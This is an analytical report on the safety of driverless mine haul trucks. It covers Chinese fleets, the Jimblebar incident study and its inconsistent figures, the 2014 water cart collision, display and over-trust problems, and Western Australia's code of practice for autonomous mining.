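State policy has made these purchases easier. In 2024 seven government departments called for a comprehensive system of smart mining by 2030. Under the current coal industry plan, "intelligent" mines are to provide 75% of production capacity by then, up from about 65% at the end of 2025. The target also covers underground mines, so it does not specifically require driverless trucks. Local governments give more direct help, including subsidies for electric trucks and charging stations. Most of the largest Chinese fleets belong to state-owned companies, which may buy trucks partly to meet policy goals. A large order from one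 of these companies is therefore weaker evidence that the trucks are profitable than the same order from a private mining company would be.

It is harder to establish how many trucks still carry a safety driver, who rides in the cab ready to take over. Yimin's trucks have no seat for one. The national totals from GlobalData and CCTV do not count trucks with safety drivers separately, or show how many staff wait nearby to help.

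### The missing accident record

There is no known accident rate for China's driverless trucks. Economic Daily and Huawei both present the trucks as safer, but neither gives a number of collisions or injuries. Huawei says transport accounted for half of the safety incidents at Yimin before the mine switched to driverless trucks, but it gives no figure for afterwards. Regulators' investigation reports and court judgments may describe accidents that the press did not cover, so the lack of press reports does not show that the trucks have had no accidents.

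National death figures are of little use for judging the safety of driverless haul trucks. China's coal mines had 328 deaths in 2025, 15.7% fewer than in 2024, according to CFi's *智能矿山建设狂飙 无人驾驶万亿风口来临* (2026), a financial website's summary of an analyst's note. The note attributes the decline to smart mining, but the total includes underground mines and does not list haul truck accidents separately. A single gas explosion in Shanxi killed 82 workers in May 2026, equal to a quarter of all the deaths in 2025.

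Economic Daily reports that the trucks are less able to recognise hazards and respond to emergencies in extreme weather and on damaged roads. An employee at Shengli East No. 2 acknowledged these shortcomings and said the mine would work on them. CiDi, by contrast, told CCTV that its trucks work steadily in rain, snow, fog and temperatures of –40°C.

Formal rules are still developing. In March 2026 the China Association for the Promotion of Industrial Development, an industry association, circulated a draft standard for the safe operation of driverless open-pit coal mines, *露天煤矿无人驾驶安全运营要求* (2026). It includes requirements for the vehicles and their radio networks.

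### First deployments abroad

Chinese suppliers have also sold driverless trucks to mines in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Their main selling point is cost. A fund analyst quoted in CFi's *＂六年暴涨近百倍＂！国产＂钢铁巨兽＂，迎来爆发期* (2026) said one project in Thailand cost 40% less than a Western system and took half as long to set up. The analyst did not name the supplier or the Western system.

CiDi earned a low single-digit percentage of its revenue abroad in 2026, but its chief executive, Albert Hu, expected a double-digit share in 2027. The company has equipped partially automated excavators in Australia and is seeking contracts in the Middle East, South America and Europe.

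EACON's first Australian trucks are at Norton Gold Fields in Western Australia, where the company is working with the mining contractor Thiess. EACON fitted its system to Komatsu HD1500s. Medianet (2026) reported in January that the first phase had tested steering, braking and obstacle detection on one converted truck. Six trucks have since begun working without safety drivers, but only on the day shift, according to Skillings. Until they also run at night, they cannot provide most of the extra hours that justify driverless trucks elsewhere in the state.

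## Jimblebar: comparing incident rates with and without drivers

Mining companies rarely publish enough data to compare the accident records of driverless and crewed trucks. The fullest comparison comes from a Western Australian mine that switched from crewed to driverless trucks. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, counted 998 haul truck incidents there. Crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer. The article does not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as BHP's Jimblebar, one of the first two mines to run Caterpillar's driverless trucks.

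The article also reports that the mine's overall incident rate fell by 91%. In their University of Queensland white paper, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this drop, rather than the 11% difference, as evidence that driverless haulage has a much lower risk of collision. The two figures measure different things, and the published numbers behind them are inconsistent.

### What counted as an incident

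The study covers July 2013 to June 2018 (BHP's financial years 2014 to 2018). Pascoe and colleagues took 1,223 reports from the mine's safety database. From each description, they worked out whether a haul truck was involved, whether a driver or the automated system was in control, what had happened and what the underlying hazard was. They counted 566 incidents with crewed trucks and 432 with driverless ones. Dividing these counts by the published rates implies about 585,000 hours of driving for crewed trucks and 499,000 for driverless trucks.

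An incident could be anything from an injury to a load of ore tipped on the wrong pile. The table groups the main types and gives their rates per million hours, calculated from the implied hours.

| What happened | Crewed incidents | Crewed rate | Driverless incidents | Driverless rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person hurt in, on or attending to a truck | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
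| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide or departure from the lane | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
| Possible collision detected by the system | – | – | 135 | 271 |
| Everything else | 201 | 344 | 71 | 142 |
| Total | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |

The difference in injuries is much larger than the difference in total incidents. Drivers mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks when heavy rocks landed in the tray or the truck jolted over rough ground. The three people hurt around driverless trucks were all attending to them. One strained a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, and another was injured during a test when the retarder, which slows the truck, engaged without warning. The third put a hand into a spinning lidar that appeared to be still. The injury rate was almost 40 times higher for trucks with drivers, so driverless trucks would still have a much lower rate even if there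 were a large error in the hours.

### Why the 11% and the 91% don't fit together

Both figures could be true. The 11% compares two kinds of truck over the whole period, while the 91% compares the whole mine's first year with its last. At their average rates, replacing every crewed truck with a driverless one would have cut the mine's rate by only 11%. A 91% fall would require driverless trucks to have had many incidents at first and very few by 2018. That is plausible, because staff were learning the system and the system was improving. For example, trucks became able to predict where crewed vehicles were heading and to slow down earlier.

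But the article's average for the whole mine over the period, 921 incidents per million hours, is inconsistent with the yearly rates of 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51. The average can't be higher than the highest yearly rate, however the hours were spread over the years.

The last year's figure of 51 incidents per million hours is doubtful for another reason. At that rate, all 1.08 million hours in the study would have produced only 55 incidents. Driverless trucks had 432 incidents over the five years, an average of 86 a year, and according to the article, the number rose while crewed incidents fell. The last year should therefore have had more than 86 incidents in only part of the 1.08 million hours.

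The published figures cannot be reconciled. The yearly chart may use a larger count of hours than the comparison between truck types, or one set of figures may contain an error. The 91% fall also depends almost entirely on the doubtful figure for the last year. In 2017, after four years of the study, the mine's rate was only 8% lower than in 2014.

The 11% difference is uncertain too, even if the hours are right. If incidents were independent, the two counts would give a 95% range for the driverless rate from 21% below the crewed rate to 1% above it. The real range is probably wider, because incidents can share a cause, such as a wet night that sends several trucks out of their lanes. The overall count therefore doesn't establish that driverless trucks had fewer incidents per hour.

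### From driver awareness to road conditions

The most common hazard for crewed trucks was a driver unaware of the situation, which accounted for 140 incidents, or a quarter of the total. Drivers cut corners into road dividers, tipped into the crusher on a red light and missed radio calls closing an area. The most common hazard for driverless trucks was the condition of the road. Wet or slippery conditions caused 116 driverless incidents, compared with 32 crewed incidents linked to rough, wet or slippery roads. Per hour of driving, road conditions caused about four times as many incidents for driverless trucks as for crewed ones.

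Drivers can slow down in the rain and warn one another by radio, but Jimblebar's driverless trucks relied on traction control and on staff to set up zones with lower speed limits. In the early stages, a truck reaching a 20 km/h zone at 60 km/h would brake at once and could slide out of its lane.

Obstacles on the road accounted for another 47 driverless incidents. The sensors could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle, so a truck might brake hard for something a driver would have ignored. Lost communications accounted for 38. Pascoe and colleagues class both as new hazards that had no equivalent in the crewed fleet.

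The largest relative increase was in incidents involving dozers and other machines that clean up spilled rock around the excavator, from three with crewed trucks to 66 with driverless ones. A driverless truck's lane can switch from one side of the excavator to the other, so a dozer operator who is not watching the site awareness display can suddenly be working in the truck's path. In 20 more incidents, the operator of a crewed machine was unaware of a driverless truck, which suggests that the mine still depended on the attention of the operators of other machines after the truck drivers were removed.

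Automation also gave people new tasks that they could get wrong. Controllers who tipped a truck's load remotely had to check the crusher light first. Light-vehicle drivers who wanted to close an area had to lock it in the system. When they forgot or didn't press the button properly, driverless trucks drove into the area. Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compares the causes of incidents with mineworkers' own experiences of the system.

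Other hazards became less common. Trucks were loaded too heavily or struck by the excavator in 107 incidents with crewed trucks and 27 with driverless ones. Part of that drop is probably real, but part may be due to less reporting. A rock dropped from too high can hurt a driver's back, which the driver reports, while the same jolt to an empty cab may go unrecorded unless it damages the truck.

### Incidents that only a computer records

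Automatic logging, by contrast, raises the count for driverless trucks. If a driver drifts half a metre out of the lane and steers back, staff learn of it only if someone reports it. A driverless truck that crosses the edge of its lane stops, and staff have to find out why. The system also records a possible collision whenever another machine's predicted path crosses the truck's, even if the two never come close.

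The driverless rate is between 11% and 78% below the crewed rate, depending on which of these events count as incidents. Excluding the 135 possible collisions detected by the system lowers the driverless rate from 866 to 595 per million hours, which is 39% below the crewed rate. Excluding the 190 lane departures as well lowers it to 215, or 78% below. The 78% figure overstates the advantage of driverless trucks, because some lane departures were real slides. The crewed total also includes 74 failures to give way, which resemble the conflicts that the system detects.

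The rates also weight every incident equally. In August 2014, a driverless truck at Jimblebar collided with a water cart that had a driver on board, and WorkSafe Western Australia investigated. The collision happened during the study period, so it should be in the total, but it would count the same as a rock falling from a tray and damaging the crusher. The database included a severity rating for each incident, but the published rates don't use it.

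Severity also depends on who is nearby. When two driverless trucks collide, as they did in heavy rain at Jimblebar in 2019, nobody is on board. This is a safety benefit, but Pascoe and colleagues warn against dismissing such accidents, because the same failure could occur next to an occupied vehicle.

A company that counts only its safety reports will miss any driverless truck incidents that staff file as financial losses. Pascoe and colleagues first searched the database only for health and safety reports and could not find some truck incidents they knew about. They found that staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as financial losses, and added those to the study.

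### The companies' own figures

In January 2018 Rio Tinto said there had been "zero injuries attributed to autonomous haul trucks" since it began using them in 2008. The trucks had moved a billion tonnes by then, which would take about 1.7 million hours of work at 290 tonnes a load and two loads an hour. Jimblebar's rate of six injuries per million hours would imply about ten injuries over that many hours.

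Rio Tinto's mines may have been safer, but a narrower definition is a more likely explanation. A company could easily attribute a strained shoulder to lifting a fuel hose rather than to the truck. The claim is still good evidence that driverless trucks had not seriously hurt anyone at Rio Tinto's mines in their first decade, because it would have been hard to attribute an injury from a collision to anything but the truck.

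Five years later the company compared collision near misses at its driverless and crewed surface mines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report about 0.27 near misses per million truck-hours at driverless sites and 2.76 at crewed ones. They caution that most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so other differences between countries could explain part of the gap.

Rio Tinto must also have used a much stricter definition than the Jimblebar study, because its rate for crewed trucks is about 350 times lower. If 360 driverless trucks each worked 6,500 hours a year, their rate of 0.27 would mean less than one near miss a year. Unless Rio Tinto combined several years of data, one more near miss could have more than doubled that rate.

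BHP has published several percentages:

| BHP's claim | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 75% fewer collision incidents | Driverless trucks at Jimblebar with BHP's mines that still used drivers |
| 65% fewer events that could have killed someone | All its Western Australian iron ore operations in 2022 with 2018 |
| 90% fewer vehicle near misses that could have killed someone | Jimblebar and Newman after introducing driverless trucks |

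The first two come from a 2022 presentation that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote. Laura Tyler, then BHP's chief technical officer, gave the third, according to AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities*.

The 75% figure is the most useful because it compares driverless and crewed operations directly, but Jimblebar also has different roads, traffic and staff from the other mines. BHP credited technology and automation with only part of the 65% fall, alongside other measures such as a programme to prevent collisions between vehicles. The 90% figure covers only the most serious near misses, so it could be right even if the total number of incidents barely changed. Any figure that BHP drew from its safety reports alone would leave out incidents that staff had filed as financial losses.

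### Deaths with crewed trucks

The US has detailed public records of deaths involving crewed trucks. *Why Do Haul Truck Fatal Accidents Keep Occurring?*, by Bellanca, Ryan and colleagues, examined 91 fatal accidents in US mines from 2005 to 2018, or 6.5 a year, using final reports from the federal mine safety regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). It counted as a haul truck any enclosed-cab vehicle rated above ten tons that mainly carries material or equipment, so many of the trucks were far smaller than those in the Pilbara.

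In 49 of the 91 accidents, the truck hit something in its surroundings or went over an edge. Of these, 29 began when the driver lost control and 15 began with equipment failure. Driverless trucks can also slide or lose their brakes, but with nobody in the cab, most of these 49 accidents would probably have killed no one. The empty cab is the strongest reason to expect fewer deaths with driverless trucks, and it would apply even if the computer drove no better than a person.

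Trucks hit and killed another 14 people, and eight accidents were collisions between vehicles. Together these make up about a quarter of the total. Driverless trucks could still kill people on foot or in other vehicles, so for these accidents the quality of the sensors, displays and traffic rules matters more. Seven of the 14 accidents involving people and seven of the eight between vehicles began with a loss of awareness.

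On 6 July 2026 a miner in Arizona died when the haul truck he was driving collided with another. Had the truck been driverless, he would not have been in it. MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026) lists his death as the 16th in US mining that year and the fourth involving powered haulage. *Worker killed in eastern Arizona copper mine accident* (Covarrubias, 2026) reports that it was also the third death since 2021 at Freeport-McMoRan's Morenci copper mine.

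On 24 July a haul truck and a light vehicle collided before dawn at Peak Downs, a coal mine in Queensland. The light vehicle's passenger died and its driver went to hospital, but the truck driver was unhurt, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). Removing the truck's driver would not by itself have protected either person in the light vehicle.

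As of late 2026, there is no known English-language report of a driverless haul truck killing anyone. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because most of the world's driverless trucks are in China and Chile also has a large fleet, so a death might not be reported in English. US records provide little evidence either, since Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment.

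### How many hours without a death are enough?

A fleet can go years without a death through luck alone. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of having none in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%, which gives

*r* = −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

A thousand trucks working 6,000 hours each in a year accumulate six million truck-hours. If nobody dies, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 0.5 per million truck-hours, or three deaths a year for that fleet. A fleet averaging three deaths a year would still have a year without any about one time in 20.

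This limit has to be below the death rate for crewed trucks to show that driverless trucks are safer. Bellanca and colleagues give the number of deaths but not the hours worked, and say little is known about which US mines use haul trucks, so the hours in the table are assumptions. The Western Australian row is based on the five fatal haul truck incidents from 2000 to 2012 that Pascoe and colleagues cite, and on an assumed average of 1,000 crewed trucks working 5,500 hours a year each.

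| Crewed trucks | Fatal accidents a year | Assumed truck-hours a year | Fatal accidents per million truck-hours | Driverless hours without a death needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, low estimate of hours | 6.5 | 10 million | 0.65 | 4.6 million |
| US, middle estimate | 6.5 | 30 million | 0.22 | 14 million |
| US, high estimate | 6.5 | 100 million | 0.065 | 46 million |
| Western Australia | 0.38 | 5.5 million | 0.07 | 43 million |

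A year without a death among 1,000 driverless trucks would be enough to show a lower rate than only the first of these. The Western Australian estimate is the most relevant, because most of the early driverless fleets replaced or worked alongside large crewed trucks in that state. To show a lower rate than that estimate, the same 1,000 trucks would have to run for about seven years without a death.

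The tonnage that driverless trucks have moved gives a rough estimate of their working hours. Komatsu's trucks had moved 11.5 billion tonnes by April 2026, and Caterpillar's had passed five billion in 2022. At 580 tonnes an hour, that is about 28 million hours. If none of those trucks had killed anyone, the upper limit on their death rate would be 0.11 deaths per million truck-hours, which is half the middle US estimate but above the Western Australian one.

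The actual hours must be higher, because Caterpillar's trucks have kept working since 2022 and smaller trucks need more hours to move the same amount of rock. The record may therefore have already beaten the Western Australian rate, or be close to beating it. But hours can be counted as death-free only where a death would have become public, so the hours worked by Chinese trucks can't be included for now.

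A single mine runs too few truck-hours to show whether driverless trucks reduce deaths. Jimblebar recorded 499,000 driverless hours with no death listed among the incidents, which gives an upper limit of six deaths per million truck-hours, more than 80 times the Western Australian estimate. A mine with 50 driverless trucks, each working 6,500 hours a year, would need about 130 years without a death to show that its death rate was below that estimate.

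## The 2014 water cart collision: when the map and the road differ

On 16 August 2014, a driverless truck at Jimblebar turned across the path of a crewed water cart and they collided. The truck was following its map, which included an intersection that nobody had marked on the ground, so the cart's driver had no sign on the road that a truck might turn there. WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes the accident without naming the mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar.

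### What happened that night

The driverless trucks were hauling waste rock on the night shift. A controller ordered one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get under the bucket of an excavator on the pit floor. The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver saw too late where the truck was going and tried to get clear. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

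WorkSafe WA lists three direct causes. The paths of the two vehicles crossed. Staff had released the loop for use in the control system without marking the intersection or telling drivers about it. When the truck detected the cart in its path, it was going about 40 km/h, too fast to stop in time.

The collision had two contributory causes. The mine had inadequate procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system, and the water cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, even though the cart had a site awareness display.

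The position of the two vehicles probably explains why the truck reacted so late. A driverless truck can't brake for every vehicle in the oncoming lane, or traffic on a two-way haul road would stop. The cart became an obstacle only where the truck's loop crossed the cart's lane. At 40 km/h, a truck covers 11 metres a second. Assuming the cart was travelling at the same speed, a gap of 100 metres would have closed in four and a half seconds. In that time the cart's driver would have had to look at the display, find the truck, notice the bend in its permission line and brake.

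Haight and Burgess-Limerick treat the driver's loss of awareness as the event that set off the collision. The regulator ranks the unmarked intersection among the direct causes, which is more convincing because the intersection was visible only on the display, not on the road.

### From survey to open road

Work on the digital map starts with a survey. Mines usually update routes and boundaries every day and send them to the trucks over Wi-Fi, according to E&MJ's *Optimizing autonomous haulage*. In the magazine's example, a truck spends Monday tipping ore to extend a stockpile northwards. It needs a surveyed boundary that marks where it may tip. By Tuesday the edge of the stockpile has moved, so Monday's boundary is out of date.

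The builder then draws the lanes, intersections and turning loops. Thiess, the mining contractor, describes this job as converting knowledge from the pit into the mine model in Caterpillar's software, and asks for strong attention to detail. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that routine requests for access to the zone interrupt builders when they need to concentrate. Software can also trace roads from haul trucks' GPS records, but it tends to make mistakes in open areas where trucks manoeuvre freely, and it can't trace a road that no truck has driven.

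The builder might have prevented the 2014 collision by placing the loop away from the cart's route or by setting a lower speed limit before the turn. For a flat, dry road and a two-second delay before braking, the Western Australian formula gives a stopping distance of 36 metres at 40 km/h and about 14 metres at 20 km/h.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code of practice recommends that mines verify survey data, approve changes to the system before making them, test them afterwards, keep a log and control who can make changes. A desk check would probably have missed the fault at Jimblebar, because the loop was in the control system as planned. Someone had to visit the intersection to see that it had no sign.

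The opposite mismatch, a wrong map and a correctly marked site, is also dangerous. In May 2018, staff at a Western Australian open pit made an error when they changed the map boundary for a driverless drill rig. The rig followed the boundary in its software and drove past a row of cones that marked the start of the crewed area. Workers spotted it behind a crewed rig and called the controller, and it stopped about 15 metres away.

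Before a road opens, the ground has to match the map in everything a driver relies on, including the position of each junction, the direction of traffic and who gives way. Signs and reflective posts can mark these features at night. In 2014 they would have given the cart's driver a reason to slow down even if the driver wasn't looking at the display. But a loop beside an excavator may be needed only until the excavator moves, so crews have to keep shifting the signs, and dust or glare can hide them.

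A mine should mark the intersection and tell the crews before it releases the road to the trucks, but Jimblebar released the loop first. The 2015 code lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" as a risk, which matches the Jimblebar collision so closely that the accident may well have prompted the entry. The code's working group, which included mine operators and manufacturers, took part in a workshop on safety standards the month after the accident.

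Staff should close a road in the reverse order, withdrawing it from the control system before anyone removes the signs or starts digging. Temporary closures need the same care, because Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks at Jimblebar drove into areas that light-vehicle drivers had forgotten to lock in the system.

Waiting for signs reduces production, which gives supervisors a reason to open roads early. If five 290-tonne trucks each make two trips an hour on a loop, keeping it closed for another half an hour loses five loads, or 1,450 tonnes. A written procedure is easy to skip when an excavator is standing idle. A mine could instead have the software keep each new road locked until someone at the intersection confirms that the signs are up, although that person could still confirm it without checking.

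Software changes need checking as well as map changes. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines put considerable effort into testing each software update before installing it, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed.

### Eighteen encounters in 53 summaries

The Jimblebar collision is one of the 53 driverless-truck incidents that Western Australia's regulator summarised between 2010 and 2021. It belongs to the largest group, 18 incidents in which a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line. Seven of those ended in a collision. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also count ten cases of lost traction on wet roads and ten mechanical or electrical failures.

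The summaries cover only a small share of incidents. Jimblebar alone recorded 432 incidents with driverless trucks in its own database over five years, many of which it did not have to report to the regulator. The summaries also leave out working hours, so no one can calculate an incident rate from them.

Seven of the 18 encounters (39%) ended in a collision, but the real share for such encounters is probably much lower. A collision leaves damage that a mine has to explain, while a near miss may go unnoticed, and the 2015 code describes near misses with oncoming vehicles only as "potentially reportable".

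Describing the group as crewed vehicles entering a truck's path can also mislead. In the 2014 collision, according to the regulator's summary, the truck turned into the water cart's path. The software had reserved the road for the truck, and the cart's driver could learn that only from the display.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote six of these encounters:

| Date | Crewed vehicle | What went wrong | Result |
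|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Water cart | Unmarked intersection; driver not fully aware of the truck's path | Collision, minor injuries |
| December 2014 | Light vehicle | Driver distracted by the display | Stopped about 4 metres apart |
| January 2015 | Light vehicle | Permission line not visible on the display | Stopped 5–10 metres apart |
| March 2016 | Water cart | Driver saw the truck on the display but misjudged the room | Collision |
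| January 2018 | Light vehicle | Driver failed to give way | Passed within 10 metres |
| June 2019 | Water cart | Driver misread the truck's position | Stopped 3 metres apart |

Water carts appear in three of the six cases. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportion may not hold for all 18, but water carts are likely to be involved in such encounters because they have to work on the roads the trucks use.

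Crewed haul trucks run into other vehicles too. In July 2015 a grader was working near the entrance to a waste dump when a haul truck turned off the ramp towards it. The grader's operator moved out of the truck's expected path and stopped, but the truck hit the grader's left side. Nobody was hurt. WorkSafe WA's *Haul truck collides with grader on active dump* reports that the truck driver did not see the grader until after the collision. In all 18 encounters with driverless trucks, the truck at least detected the conflict and braked.

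### Why drivers misread the display

In the June 2019 near miss, a light tower shone into the windscreen of a water cart at night and hid the intersection from its driver. The driver checked the map on the display instead, misread the truck's position and entered the intersection in front of it. A display is most useful when drivers can't see the road, but they then can't check their reading of the display against the road.

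In December 2014, a display between the front seats distracted a light-vehicle driver, but the junction may also have contributed to the incident. It was a Y-intersection, which breached the mine's traffic management plan, and the mine was already rebuilding it as a T-intersection. Drivers can more easily look both ways when they join the main road at a right angle, so the new layout might have helped even if the display had stayed where it was.

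In January 2015, a driver noticed the truck's lights but was still zooming out on the display when the truck turned. The permission line was in the system, but the driver had to operate the display to see it and had only seconds to do so.

In March 2016, a water cart driver moved onto an active haul road on a ramp, saw an approaching truck on the screen and decided there was enough room to continue. The truck braked when it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and it slid into the cart. A clearer display would not have prevented this collision, because the driver had seen the truck but misjudged how much space the two vehicles needed.

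Based on these cases, manufacturers could put the screen closer to the driver's line of sight, keep the permission lines of nearby trucks in view at every zoom level, and sound a warning when two paths are about to cross. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend designing such displays with the people who use them and testing prototypes in simulators. Designers can use a simulator to safely measure how long a driver takes to find a truck.

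Warnings can also become too frequent. At Northparkes, an Australian underground mine, people supervising automated loaders had to acknowledge a stream of fault messages useful only to engineers. At least once, an operator who had grown used to these messages failed to react to a critical error. A display that sounded an alarm for every truck on a busy ramp could have the same effect. Warnings are more useful if limited to trucks whose paths conflict with the vehicle's, but the software then has to predict where the driver is going.

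### Trusting the truck to stop

In January 2018 a driverless truck approached an intersection with its permission line showing a right turn. As it began to turn, a light vehicle came from the opposite direction. The truck detected the risk and stopped, and the light vehicle drove straight through the intersection, less than ten metres away. Its driver did not give way, stop, make an emergency call or report the incident, and the mine found out from replays.

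Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver was probably relying on the truck to stop. They call this over-trust, meaning that people change their behaviour because they believe a machine will protect them. They argue mainly that a driver could hardly fail to notice a haul truck at that distance. The driver's silence afterwards is weaker evidence, since someone who had not noticed the truck would have had nothing to report. The published summary gives no account from the driver, so inattention remains possible.

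Over-trust is a plausible danger even if this case is uncertain. A driver who cuts in front of a truck and sees it stop learns that cutting in saves time, and each repetition reinforces the habit. But a truck that stops easily on a dry road may slide on a wet one. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that a driver who relies on the truck to stop when it loses traction could be killed.

They recommend teaching people what the trucks can't do, supervising drivers and enforcing the road rules. Thiess lists "trust (but not over-reliance) in technology" among the attributes it wants in its control staff, and the same attitude would help anyone who drives near the trucks. Replays help with enforcement because they can reveal near misses that nobody reported. However, if drivers expect punishment for every near miss, they may become less willing to report those that the trucks don't record.

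Better braking and sensing could also strengthen the habit, because careless drivers get fewer frights when trucks stop more reliably. A mine that improves its trucks therefore still has to enforce the rule that light vehicles give way.

### Detecting a conflict earlier

In 2014 the truck detected the cart but could not stop in time. Longer-range sensors would have helped only if the software had also predicted that the two vehicles would reach the turn at the same time. Jimblebar's trucks later gained path prediction, so a truck could wait before the turn until the cart had passed.

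Prediction works best when a vehicle keeps to its course. A cart that has been driving straight along a road will probably continue, but a dozer pushing rock around an excavator may reverse at any moment. The software will miss some real conflicts if it allows for too few possible movements, but allowing for all of them would make the trucks stop constantly.

Detection systems can also fail or be out of use. In October 2018 a driverless drill rig in Western Australia hit a parked light vehicle while moving to a new position. Nobody was hurt, and the mine took its other driverless machines out of service to test their detection systems.

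The following May, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a crewed excavator moved into the strip where a semi-autonomous dozer was working, and the dozer reversed into it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that no collision avoidance system was operating at the time. The dozer hit the excavator several times on its way to its programmed coordinates and stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

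### Taking the driver out of the water cart

A driverless water truck needs no display because the central software assigns it its own permission line. If the cart at Jimblebar had been driverless, the system would not have reserved the same piece of road for both vehicles, whether or not the intersection had a sign. Even if they had collided, nobody would have been in the cab to be injured.

Rio Tinto announced driverless water trucks for its Gudai-Darri mine in June 2021. IBTimes Australia's *Rio Tinto to deploy world's first fully autonomous water trucks at Gudai-Darri* (2021) gives their capacity as 160,000 litres, compared with 120,000 for the company's largest existing water truck. The larger truck needs a quarter fewer refills to spread the same amount of water. Rio Tinto planned to run the trucks under the same system as its haul trucks, and said that system improves safety by reducing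 the number of people working around heavy machinery.

Caterpillar (2022) reported that a driverless version of its 789D water truck was working at Gudai-Darri by September 2022. The company released a commercial version after several years of testing there, according to Mining Magazine's *Caterpillar unveils commercial autonomous water trucks*.

Caterpillar's *Cat® 777G water truck* claims that the driverless system follows watering plans with "100% compliance" and so avoids overwatering or underwatering the road. That could make haulage safer, because overwatered ramps have caused driverless trucks to slide. But the claim comes from the manufacturer, and following a plan exactly helps only if the plan is right. If rain has wetted a ramp, someone has to change the plan before the truck waters that ramp.

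Driverless water trucks would also not change many of the encounters in the Western Australian summaries, because the 18 cases include graders, dozers, service vehicles and light vehicles as well as water carts. Drivers of those other vehicles would still have to watch for driverless haul trucks turning across their path, and now for driverless water trucks too.

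## The Western Australian code of practice: who may enter the autonomous zone

The water cart in the 2014 collision had a site awareness display and was working in the autonomous zone. A vehicle without a display would have had even less protection, so mines control who and what may enter the zone. Western Australia's main guidance on driverless mining is *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, a 30-page code of practice that the Department of Mines and Petroleum issued in 2015. The code took 18 months to prepare, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Safety first with world-leading autonomous code*. It also covers drills, dozers and underground loaders.

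### What an operator has to show

Following the code will usually satisfy the law, but the code is not itself law, and an operator may use another method that is at least as safe. Courts can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and which precautions were reasonable. Inspectors can cite it when they order a mine to fix a problem or stop work. If a pickup strayed into a zone marked only by cones, for example, a prosecutor could point to the code's advice on perimeter protection, and the operator could answer that its own arrangement was just as safe.

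In the code, "must" marks a legal duty and "should" marks a recommendation. A company proposing a new driverless mine must submit a project management plan to the department. A company adding driverless machines to an existing mine should submit an addendum to its plan. The plan sets out where the zone is, which tasks people will do inside it, how the safety systems work and can fail, and how the mine will train staff and handle emergencies.

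Under the code, a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a crewed one, even if the system loses communications. No single mine can prove this from its record of deaths, so operators have to rely mainly on risk assessments and tests.

The code does not cover remote operations centres, although the plan has to describe the control room. Rio Tinto and Roy Hill both supervise Pilbara trucks from Perth, so the controller who answers a driver's request to enter the zone may work in a building outside the code's scope.

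### Separation before training

The code recommends the hierarchy of control, a standard ranking of workplace safety measures. Those that remove a hazard come first, and those that depend on people's behaviour come near the bottom. A separate road for light vehicles ranks above driver training or signs because it still works when a driver is tired or distracted.

The code's primary controls include stopping work in bad weather, providing alternative routes for people who don't work with the trucks, limiting some functions to authorised staff, and changing a truck's route or lowering its speed. Contingency controls, such as systems that shut down safely when a part fails, limit the harm if something still goes wrong.

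The legal wording does not follow this ranking. Workers "must" be competent, and the mine must document how it assessed them, but an operator only "should" separate driverless trucks from crewed operations "where possible". The difference has a practical reason, since any mine can train its staff but graders and water carts have to use the trucks' roads. Still, the operator is left to judge what is possible, and separation can be expensive, as at Bagdad, which had to build two tunnels to keep light vehicles out of its zone.

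### The revision has not appeared

The department issued the code under a 1994 mining safety law. Western Australia has since brought in the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 and new mining regulations in 2022. Martin Ralph, WorkSafe's chief inspector of mines, said the regulator was reviewing the code to reflect the new law and changes in technology, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

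No revised edition appears to have come out by late 2026. The web page for the Department of Mines and Petroleum code, last updated in February 2025, still describes the code as guidance on the 1994 Act. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an entry on a government website for businesses, recommends the same code for help complying with current law.

Slow approvals may be part of the reason. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) records members' concerns about how long draft codes take to process. The committee expected the three additional mining guidance officers in the state budget to help. It also endorsed the new code on roads and traffic, but the communique does not mention a revised code for driverless machines.

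Mines still have binding duties in the meantime. The 2022 regulations class roads and other vehicle areas as a principal mining hazard, meaning one that could kill several people. Every operator must have a plan for managing that hazard, which covers matters such as road design, traffic, training and signs.

### Getting into the zone and out again

The 2015 code lists the elements of access control but leaves the design to each mine. The table shows a typical sequence.

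| Step | What has to be true | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Trucks stay in and other traffic stays out | Software for the trucks, an earth bank or fence for everyone else |
| Gate | Only permitted traffic passes | A boom gate or a guard; a sign only informs |
| Person | The driver has the right training | A supervisor or a card reader |
| Vehicle | The transmitter and display work | A test with the control room |
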